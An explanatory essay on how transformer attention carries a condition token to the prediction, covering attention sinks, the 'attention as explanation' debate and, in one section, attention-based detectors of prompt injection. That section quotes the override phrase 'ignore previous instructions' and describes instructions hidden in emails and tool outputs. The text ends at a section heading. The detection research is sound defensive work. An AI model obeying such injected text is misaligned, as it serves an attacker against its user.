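# Attention to condition tokens and where fine-tuned language models apply learned rules

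## Conditional rules and how a transformer carries a condition to its prediction

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. During training, a transformer can learn a conditional rule of the form "if the text contains A, continue with B". For example, if every Bob in the training data is a builder, a model that has learned this rule gives most of its probability to "builder" after the prompt "This person is named Bob and works as a". The name is the rule's condition, the job is its target, and "Bob", the piece of the prompt that makes the rule apply, is the condition token. This example follows one from Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), who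 trained small transformers on five such rules in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the longer first stage, the model learns to predict the next token on a large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on narrower data to change particular behaviours. Either stage can put a rule into the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs.

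The condition is in the prompt and changes from one prompt to the next. The model makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt, and the prompt ends with "works as a" whether the person is Bob or Charlie. So some vector inside the network must differ between Bob and other names, that difference must reach the final position, and some component must convert it into a higher probability for "builder". The conversion may happen before or after the information moves to the final position.

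### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which in most models are words or parts of words. Bruijns and colleagues used a synthetic language in which a phrase such as "is named" is one token, as is "Bob". Split the same way, the example prompt has five tokens: "This person", "is named", "Bob", "and", and "works as a". A lookup table turns each token into a vector called its embedding, which has 128 numbers in their models and thousands in a large one. Transformers also need information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added it to the embeddings. Many later models, including the rule-trained ones, instead rotate the vectors that attention compares, so that the distance between two tokens affects how well their vectors match.

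The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward network, and both add their output to the vector at a position instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales vectors along the way.) After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function named the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use this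 to split a prediction into the direct contributions of single components.

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so at "works as a" it has no access to the vector at "Bob". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls attention "the only module that communicates information between positions". If changing the name changes the probability of "builder", attention must have carried information from the name to the final position.

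*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with a model that has no layers, only an embedding and an output matrix. Such a model can learn only which tokens tend to follow the current one. After "works as a", it would predict each job at its overall frequency in the training data, whether or not the sentence is about Bob.

A causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask, a position in a training text could read the token it has to predict. The mask matters for conditional rules because only the final position has access to the whole prompt, and the network's computation at "Bob" cannot use the later words "works as a".

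### One attention head, with numbers

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel and add up their results. From the stream at each position, a head computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of the attending position and the keys of the available positions determine how much weight each position gets. The values are what the head passes on. For position $i$ the head adds

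$$\sum_{j\le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

to the stream. Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the output matrix $W_O$ brings the value back to the format of the residual stream. The fraction on the right is the softmax again: exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. The result $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which programmers implement by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity.

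In this example with invented numbers, the final position, "works as a", attends to itself and the four tokens before it. The query is $(2,1,0,1)$, so $d_k = 4$ and the scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$. The vectors $vW_O$ have only two entries to keep the output readable. The first entry raises the logit of "builder", and the second raises the logit of "doctor".

| Token | Key | $q\cdot k$ | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight | $vW_O$ | Contribution |
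|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This person | (0,0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| is named | (0,1,0,1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.10) |
| Bob | (2,1,0,1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.730 | (4, 0) | (2.92, 0) |
| and | (0,0,2,0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.036 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| works as a | (1,0,0,0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.099 | (1, 2) | (0.10, 0.20) |

The exponentials sum to 27.52, and 20.09 divided by 27.52 gives "Bob" its weight of 0.730. The head adds (3.02, 0.30) to the stream. This multiplies the odds of "builder" against "doctor" by $e^{2.72}$, or about 15, and nearly all of that increase comes from "Bob".

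Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ noticeably lowers the attention weight on "Bob", which would otherwise be 0.96. Dot products of vectors with many dimensions tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish, so that training can hardly correct the weights.

The last three columns of the table separate where a head attends from what it moves from those positions, which Elhage and colleagues stress are independent. A head could therefore implement the rule in more than one way. Its queries and keys could match only on "Bob". Or it could attend to any name, giving "Charlie" the same weight of 0.730 as "Bob". Only the vector it carries would then differ, with (4, 0) for Bob and (0, 0) for Charlie, and the attention weight would be the same whether or not the rule applies.

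Elhage and colleagues showed that heads in one-layer models without feed-forward networks amount to tables of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token A and the present token B together raise the probability of a next token C. "Bob … works as a → builder" has this shape. They also found that these heads make a characteristic error. A single head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it carries from "keep" does not depend on the token that attends. Similarly, a head that moves "builder" from "Bob" to "works as a" would also raise the probability of "builder" after "lives in" if "lives in" attended to "Bob" equally strongly, and other components would have to cancel that increase.

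### Direct and indirect routes

So far, the final position has attended to "Bob" and received its value in one step. With two or more layers, the information can also pass through another token. In layer 1, the token "and" attends to "Bob", which adds some information about the name to the stream at "and". In layer 2, the final position attends to "and" and receives that information. If "and" gives "Bob" a weight of 0.5 and the final position gives "and" a weight of 0.6, the two heads together act like one head with a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on "Bob". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. The rule could still work if the final position's own weight on "Bob" were close to zero in both layers.

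A condition can also act on a later head by changing where that head attends. The standard example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. The induction head uses this information in its keys to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. The induction head's attention weights show where it attends, but not that the match depended on the earlier head.

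Elhage and colleagues found that indirect routes through virtual attention heads added little in their two-layer models. They expected these heads to matter more in larger models, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from two larger, though now old, models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. The researchers gave them prompts containing a few labelled examples, such as a film review followed by "Positive", and then an unlabelled case. In the early layers the label words gathered information from the text before them, and in the later layers the final position took that information from the label words. Cutting the label words off from the preceding text in the first five layers changed the models' answers markedly. The same cut in the last five layers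 made almost no difference, because by then the label words already held what the final position needed. Cutting off random other words also had almost no effect.

Layer 1 heads work on the embeddings, before any attention has taken place, so the residual stream at each position contains information only about that token and possibly its place in the sequence. An attention weight on "Bob" in layer 1 therefore means that the final position is reading the word "Bob", and a weight on "and" cannot bring in information about the name. From layer 2 on, neither inference is safe, because earlier attention may have moved information between positions.

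The same fact limits what layer 1 can do. The embedding of "Bob" is identical in "This person is named Bob" and "This person works for Bob", so a layer-1 head at the final position can distinguish the two only by distance. To distinguish them properly, the model must first use a layer to move information from the preceding words into the residual stream at "Bob". A single layer can be enough in a synthetic language where each token always has one meaning. In ordinary text, a condition often spans several tokens, so I expect it to reach the final position in a later layer.

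By the later layers, the vector at the condition token also holds more than the word itself. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward networks add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token, before attention in the upper layers extracts "Apple" from it. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, describe the same sequence for "LeBron James professionally plays", where "basketball" emerges at the name and attention then moves it to the end. The causal mask keeps the subject's vector from depending on later tokens, so the network has to add these facts before it processes the question. Consistent with this, when Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's vector into its 50 top-ranked tokens, close to half of those in the later layers were related to the subject, far more than are needed to answer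 any one question. A rule about Bob could work in the same way, with "builder" already present at "Bob" when the final position attends to it.

### Three questions about where a rule is computed

"Where the model computes the rule" can mean at least three things: where the final position reads the condition, where the network turns the condition into the target, and where the target becomes the top prediction. These places can be many layers apart in a deep model, though they nearly coincide in a one-layer model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-layer model that switches from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. They found that information about the phrase reaches the final position in layers 3 to 7, while the last layer's feed-forward network produces most of the switch.

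Looking only for the target therefore tends to place a rule in too late a layer. A common way to look for the target is the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the stream at a middle layer, as if the model ended there. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version, with a trained translation step for each layer, on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The top-ranked tokens in early layers were mostly very frequent ones such as "the", and later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80 percent of them. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers rose to the top in the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them in the second half. Finding "the" ranked first at layer 3 is therefore not evidence that the condition hasn't arrived yet.

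A large attention weight on "Bob" in an early layer shows where the final position could have read the condition, but not whether or how later layers used it.

Papers also number layers differently. Bruijns and colleagues count from 1, so their L1 is the first layer. Kulumba and colleagues count from 0, so their layers 3 to 7 are the fourth to the eighth. The model comparisons below use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of all layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) also uses relative depth, and reports that models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters combine information about a trigger phrase between 7.5 and 25 percent of the depth. The same fraction can cover very different numbers of layers. The first quarter of a 32-layer model contains eight attention blocks, but in a four-layer model it contains just one, which allows only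 the direct route.

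## Measuring attention from the final position to a condition token

The basic measure is the attention weight $\alpha_{T,c}^{\ell,h}$ from the final position $T$ to the condition token $c$, in layer $\ell$ and head $h$. In the prompt "This person is named Bob and works as a", it is the share of attention that one head gives to "Bob" from the final "a". Researchers can record it without changing the model's computation. Each head yields one weight per prompt. Meta's Llama-2 has 1,024 heads in its 7-billion-parameter version and 5,120 in its 70-billion-parameter version, so comparing layers or prompts requires summarising the weights.

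### Heads, tokens and prompts

Averaging attention over the heads of a layer gives one number per layer, but it can hide a single head that attends strongly to the condition token. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and one of them gives "Bob" a weight of 0.90 while the other 31 give it 0.01. The mean is 0.038, the same as if every head gave "Bob" a weight of 0.038 and none attended to it strongly. Measuring each head separately avoids this problem, but among a thousand heads, a few will differ between two small sets of prompts by chance, so researchers need to choose heads using some prompts and test them on others.

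Many conditions span several tokens. Earlier work had found that the last token of a name matters most, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues mostly saw the same in Llama-2. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., however, the model attended very little to "Jr." and most to "Oubre". They therefore use the maximum attention weight over all tokens of the name. Another option is to sum the weights. If the three parts of the name had weights of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.02, the maximum would be 0.25 and the sum 0.32, while the last token alone would suggest that the model ignores the name. The sum is easy to interpret because it is the share of a head's attention that goes to the whole condition, but it tends to grow with the condition's length. For example, ten tokens with a weight of 0.03 each have a sum of 0.30 but a maximum of 0.03.

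Averaging over prompts is safe only if the condition is about equally far from the end in all of them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance in GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, averaging over all layers and heads. Compared with a token 5 positions back, a token 10 positions back received 38 to 52 percent less attention, depending on the model, and a token 50 positions back received 79 to 90 percent less. So a condition will tend to get more attention near the end of the prompt than near the start, whether or not the model has learned a rule about it.

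For this reason, a weight means little without a comparison. The most useful comparison replaces only the condition token, using one that triggers no rule, such as "Charlie" for "Bob". If the final position gives "Bob" 0.30 and "Charlie" 0.28, nearly all of the weight on "Bob" is what any name would get there. Both names should have the same number of tokens, or every later position shifts. A researcher can also keep "Bob" and change the ending to "lives in", where the rule about jobs does not apply, to test whether the attention depends on what the model has to predict.

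A model can use the condition even when the difference between "Bob" and "Charlie" is zero. As the previous section explained, a head can attend equally to every name and carry a different vector for each. The measure has to include those vectors to detect this.

### The attention contribution

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the attention contribution of a condition token $c$ to the final position $T$ through one head as

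$$a_{T,c}^{\ell,h} = \alpha_{T,c}^{\ell,h}\,\bigl(x_c^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h}\bigr)\,W_O^{\ell,h}.$$

The term $a_{T,c}^{\ell,h}$ is the condition token's part of the head's sum from the previous section. The value vector in this term is the token's residual stream from the previous layer, $x_c^{\ell-1}$, times the value matrix $W_V$. Summing over heads gives the token's total contribution in that layer, $a_{T,c}^{\ell} = \sum_h a_{T,c}^{\ell,h}$.

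The vector's norm, or length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), gives a single number. For one head, it equals the attention weight times the norm of the vector being passed on. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed this measure, arguing that attention weights alone leave out the effect of the transformed vector.

Attention weight and the length of the vector a token adds can rank tokens in opposite order. Suppose the final position gives the first token of a prompt a weight of 0.80, and that token's value vector has a norm of 0.1 after multiplication by the output matrix. The token then adds a vector of length 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the condition token has a weight of 0.05, a sixteenth as much, but its vector has a norm of 4, it adds a vector of length 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, which is two and a half times as long.

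### Attention sinks

These invented numbers resemble what happens in real models. Many heads give most of their attention to one token, called an attention sink, even if it has nothing to do with the prediction. The sink is usually the first token in the text. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that, in five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the sink's value vector had a median norm between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

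A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant in a text still has to put its attention somewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which is about language models that generate text by diffusion, derives why a token with a small value vector is a harmless place for it. By the triangle inequality, a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the value norms:

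$$\Bigl\|\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Bigr\| \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|v_j\|.$$

If most of the weight lies on tokens with small norms, the output is small and the stream barely changes.

Researchers are still studying why the first token takes this role. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) points to the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so it receives its own value vector unmixed, while later positions receive an average of several. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that this averaging gives the first token's vector a different variance from the others, and that a few very active neurons in the feed-forward networks then amplify the difference. They could create a sink at any position by changing the attention mask or raising the variance at a chosen token.

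Setting the first token's value vector to zero tests whether a sink carries anything the model needs. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) did this in heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention, and concluded that the vector carries no useful meaning there. Other evidence suggests that the sink has a more active role. Almost every position attends to it, so its value vector adds nearly the same small vector everywhere. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes this as a shared bias, and found that rotating the heads' outputs towards it improved the performance of models that process several kinds of input. But a vector that is the same at every position, whatever the prompt contains, cannot carry information about whether a rule applies.

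Sinks distort measurements of attention to a condition in two ways. First, they leave little weight for other tokens, so the raw weight can understate the condition's share. If the first token receives 0.80, a condition token at 0.05 has a quarter of what remains. Second, sinks vary in strength between heads. *Surgery* (2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 a weak one. A fall in raw attention to the condition from one layer to the next may therefore reflect only a stronger sink.

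If the condition token is itself the sink, the error goes the other way and attention to the token is inflated. Dangal and Shakya found that attention in LLaMA-3.2-1B at a distance of exactly 100 tokens was more than three times its value at 5 tokens, because their sampling had put the target at the start of the text. They excluded that distance. A study of rules has the same problem if its prompts begin with the name. Comparing "Bob" with "Charlie" at that position helps because the sink raises attention to both names equally.

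The norm also has weaknesses, one of which is that it ignores direction. In the two-entry vectors of the previous section, the first entry raises the logit of "builder" and the second raises that of "doctor". A contribution of (0.20, 0) therefore favours "builder", while (0.20, 0.20) has a larger norm but leaves the odds between the two jobs unchanged. Two heads can also add opposite vectors that cancel, so summing the norms of single heads can overstate their combined contribution to the stream. Raw norms are also hard to compare across layers, because a vector of length 0.20 matters more in a stream of length 1 than in one of length 50. A large norm shows that the condition token added something substantial, but it takes a further test to determine whether that addition favours the target.

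### Attention and correct answers in Llama-2

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used both measures to study factual errors. They treated a question as a set of constraints the answer must satisfy. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in", the constraint is the player's name. These constraints resemble the conditions of learned rules, since the model must read the name to give the right year, but the model learned the facts in ordinary pretraining. The researchers built ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts and ran them on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Seven of the datasets have one constraint per question, and three have two.

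When the models answered correctly, the constraint tokens tended to make larger contributions to the final position. The researchers then trained a logistic regression classifier, SAT Probe, to predict from attention alone whether an answer would be right. Its input for each head in each layer is the largest attention weight from the final position to any constraint token. A second version used the norms of the contributions instead. For comparison, they used the model's confidence, defined as the probability it gave to its answer.

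They scored these predictors by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the seven datasets with one constraint, the results were:

| Question about | 7B: confidence | 7B: weights | 7B: norms | 70B: confidence | 70B: weights | 70B: norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
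| Football team's founding year | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Film's director | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Song's performer | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Location of headquarters | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

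Attention did much better than guessing on every type of question, and much better than confidence on questions about mother tongue and citizenship. Confidence was better on most of the others. Unlike a single confidence value, attention can also show which of two constraints an answer is likely to violate, but the probe's accuracy varied on these two-constraint questions. When the 13-billion-parameter model had to name a word with a given first and last letter, the AUROC was 0.93 for the first letter and only 0.61 for the last.

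Norms did little better than raw weights, which is surprising given the sink example. This is probably because the classifier rescales every input and learns a separate coefficient for each head, so it can compensate for heads whose value vectors are generally long or short. Someone comparing two tokens on a map of raw weights doesn't have this correction.

Restricting the probe to the first half of the layers left its accuracy about the same in the two smaller models and lowered it slightly in the 70-billion-parameter model. The attention pattern that predicts success is therefore present well before the output, but this result does not show where the model turns the name into an answer.

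None of these experiments changed the attention, so they cannot show that more attention causes better answers. Attention weights alone predicted a player's popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, and the models answered more accurately about popular players. Popularity cannot fully explain the link between attention and accuracy, because it predicted correct answers to the basketball questions less well than attention did (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.81). But a model that has learned a lot about a player might produce both a distinctive vector at the name and a correct answer, with the extra attention as a side effect.

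Llama-2 is now several generations old. Researchers also used similar measurements in 2022 to detect triggers in backdoored BERT models and in 2024 to detect answers that contradict a supplied text. The application they have tested on 2026 models is prompt injection detection.

### Choosing heads: Attention Tracker

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in data that a model processes. For example, a user may ask for a summary of an email that contains "ignore previous instructions" and a new task. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Attention Tracker* that when such an attack works, the last token of the prompt attends less to the user's instruction and more to the injected one. The user's instruction is a condition in the sense used here, though it is long and has no single fixed target.

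For each head, they add up the attention weights from the last token to all tokens of the instruction $I$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{\ell,h}(I) = \sum_{i\in I}\alpha_{T,i}^{\ell,h}.$$

They then pick the heads in which this sum reliably falls under attack. To do so, they had GPT-4 write 30 harmless sentences and made an attacked copy of each by appending a simple "ignore previous instruction" command. A head qualifies if

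$$\mu_N - k\,\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\,\sigma_A,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sum over normal ($N$) and attacked ($A$) prompts, and $k$ is usually 4. Take a head with a mean of 0.60 on normal prompts and 0.20 on attacked ones. With standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, the comparison is 0.48 against 0.36, and the head qualifies. If the first standard deviation were 0.08 instead, it would be 0.28 against 0.36, and the head would fail in spite of the same difference in means. The detector averages the sums of the chosen heads into a focus score and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

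The choice of heads had a large effect. On deepset, a public set of injection attacks, Llama-3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.821 with all heads and 0.986 with $k=4$, which kept 0.3 percent of the heads, or about three. A stricter rule that kept 0.1 percent lowered the AUROC to 0.869. So the average over all heads contains the signal, but hundreds of irrelevant heads obscure much of it, and relying on too few heads is fragile. Most of the useful heads were in the first few or the middle layers. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and two test sets, AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00.

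Hung and colleagues concluded that heads chosen on their artificial sentences work on other data too. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this in October 2026 on the same five models with more realistic attacks. In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a model works as an agent that calls tools, and the injection sits in what a tool returns. LLMail-Inject contains attacks on a simulated email assistant. Kawasaki and Lee also built an alternative, AttnDA, which uses all heads and gives each a positive or negative coefficient depending on how its focus changes under attack. They fitted both methods either on artificial sentences or on a separate part of the same dataset. The average AUROCs were:

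| Test data | Attention Tracker, artificial sentences | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, artificial sentences | AttnDA, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On InjecAgent, the original method worked well once it could choose heads on similar data, so its earlier choice of heads had failed to transfer. On AgentDojo, the method scored only 0.62 even with heads chosen on AgentDojo itself, while AttnDA scored 0.94. Attention therefore did contain information about these attacks, but the original method's selection rule discards it. The rule keeps only heads that attend less to the user's instruction when an attack is present, and in Qwen2-1.5B, 42 percent of the heads attended more. Kawasaki and Lee had a small sample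 of just 51 usable AgentDojo cases, and the direction of this change was unstable for about a quarter of the heads.

The same study found two measurement problems in the public code for Attention Tracker. The code divides attention to the instruction by attention to the instruction and data together, rather than computing the published sum. This ratio leaves out any attention that goes to a sink outside both. An error also shifted the boundaries of the instruction for some models, so the code measured attention to some wrong tokens. The same mistake is possible whenever someone measures attention to a condition, and printing the tokens at the chosen positions is a way to check for it before relying on the results.

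A second test from October 2026, in Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, divided attacks by whether they worked. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They again chose the heads on artificial sentences, which left 19 in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. For attacks that the model obeyed, Attention Tracker separated attacked from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. For attacks that the model did not obey, the AUROCs were 0.691 and 0.636. PIShield, a classifier trained to recognise injections from the residual stream, showed the opposite pattern on Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones.

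For conditional rules, this is the more informative of the two studies because it links attention to what the model did. The final position can contain information that an instruction is present even when the model doesn't act on it, and attention in the chosen heads followed the model's action more closely. The link is still a correlation, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type. They also used single prompts in one fixed format instead of full agent runs.

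Their results may also explain part of the poor score on AgentDojo. Kawasaki and Lee labelled prompts by whether they contained an injection, regardless of what the model did with it, and Attention Tracker would probably miss attacks that the model ignored. Neither study tested whether a threshold set on one kind of data works on another, because AUROC compares rankings and needs no threshold. With an AUROC of 0.57, any threshold is unlikely to work well. Even where the AUROC is high, the right threshold could differ between datasets.

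### Models that expose only some of their attention

In some recent models, attention weights can be read at only some layers. Qwen3.6 has a hybrid architecture in which only every fourth layer uses full attention, so Gupta and Tembey could read weights at only 10 of its 40 layers (3, 7 and so on up to 39, counting from 0). The other 30 layers also move information between positions, but they use a mechanism that needs less compute and does not produce a separate softmax weight for each earlier token. If information about the condition reaches the final position in one of these layers, the transfer will not appear in an attention map. A plot of attention by layer therefore has gaps, and its first visible peak may come later than the first transfer.

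Attention in full attention layers is also harder to measure because fast software for running transformers never stores the complete table of attention weights. Researchers have to switch to a slower method, which in a test by Kawasaki and Lee raised memory use for a 2,048-token prompt from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes. Most of the extra memory is unnecessary here, since attention from the final position is only the last row of each table.

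### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Researchers were debating what attention weights show before most worked on large transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, such as how much the output changes when a word is left out. Different attention weights should then also lead to a different prediction.

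Jain and Wallace found that the rank correlation between attention and importance was mostly below 0.5, and around 0.1 on one task, sorting newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. They could also construct very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. For one negative film review, the model attended most to the word "waste", but it gave the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive, with weights that put most of the attention on "was". A reader would draw incompatible explanations from the two attention maps.

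Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the constructed weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with the rest of its parameters. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Even if other weights could lead to the same prediction, the actual weights may still have played a part in it. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, attention can be one explanation among several.

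"Attention is not not Explanation" reports that forcing equal attention to all words hardly changed performance on two news datasets. F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) were 0.960 instead of 0.964 and 0.934 instead of 0.942. Such tasks cannot show whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the models do not need attention to solve them. A further experiment used the learned weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On medical records of patients with and without diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the weights learned by the BiLSTM. It scored only 0.503 with adversarial weights, which came from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. On a second medical task, anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones. The learned weights thus usually contained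 real information about which words matter, but on some tasks quite different weights contained it too.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, maintain that the formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong, and propose keeping only the components of the attention weights that affect the output. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both original positions in this debate rest mainly on experiments and that there is no theory to decide between them.

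Jain and Wallace (2019) also tested a simple network that processes each word separately before averaging. Attention correlated much more strongly with importance in this network than in a BiLSTM, for instance 0.69 compared with about 0.39 on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In a BiLSTM, the vector at each word already contains information about its neighbours, so attention to "was" can carry some of what "waste" contributed. A transformer's first layer resembles the simple network and its later layers resemble the BiLSTM, so the same attention weight on "Bob" is weaker evidence that the model is using the name when it occurs in a later layer.

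### Raising attention to see what happens

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya examined the dispute in language models by changing attention instead of only recording it. They suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help a model keep track of context. They added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2.0 to the scores of all function tokens before each softmax. At $\delta = 2.0$, average attention to these tokens rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and by 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

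GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain in performance at any distance after correction for the number of tests. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got somewhat worse at long ones, with a total effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly reflects a computation that happens elsewhere, and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, regardless of how much attention they receive.

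The experiment is good evidence that more attention to a class of tokens does not automatically help, but weaker evidence for the general conclusion. The two LLaMA models had only two random seeds each, and the researchers call the harm in the larger one preliminary. The 16 to 24 percent rise in attention was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014. They checked it only for tokens 5 positions back, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, where an attention sink may have absorbed the change.

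In a further experiment, Dangal and Shakya compared how well models retrieve one of several names from a text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 percent of trials, against 58.5 percent for LLaMA-3.2-1B. By their own measurements, attention falls less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so its better retrieval seems consistent with what the fall in attention would predict, although they present it as the opposite. Stronger evidence for their view is that both models retrieved better at 80 tokens than at 10, while average attention fell steeply over that range. But the spacing between the competing names also changed with distance, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of distance.

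The biggest difference from the question of conditional rules is that the intervention added the same constant to the attention score of every function token, in every head and layer. A constant of 2.0 multiplies the exponential of each function token's score by about 7.4, but the attention weights must still sum to 1, so tokens that receive the same boost take little weight from each other. Within a head that has the same queries and keys as before, the ratio between any two function tokens' weights stays the same. If a prediction depends on one preposition, this intervention does not help the model single it out. It also disturbs heads unrelated to the prediction, and any harm there can cancel a benefit elsewhere.

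The narrower claim about a rule involving Bob is that the final position needs information from the "Bob" token. Attention blocking tests this directly by setting the attention weight from the final position to "Bob" to zero in chosen layers and measuring how much the probability of "builder" falls.

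## Attention by layer in a small model trained on five rules

Bruijns and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language to test whether the order of the training data affects what fine-tuning can later change. Because they designed the language, they knew every rule, every training sentence that broke one, and which token made a rule apply. Nobody knows all of this for ordinary pretraining text. The models have four layers with four attention heads each and about 0.8 million weights in those layers. Training one takes just under three minutes on a single graphics card.

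### The language and its rules

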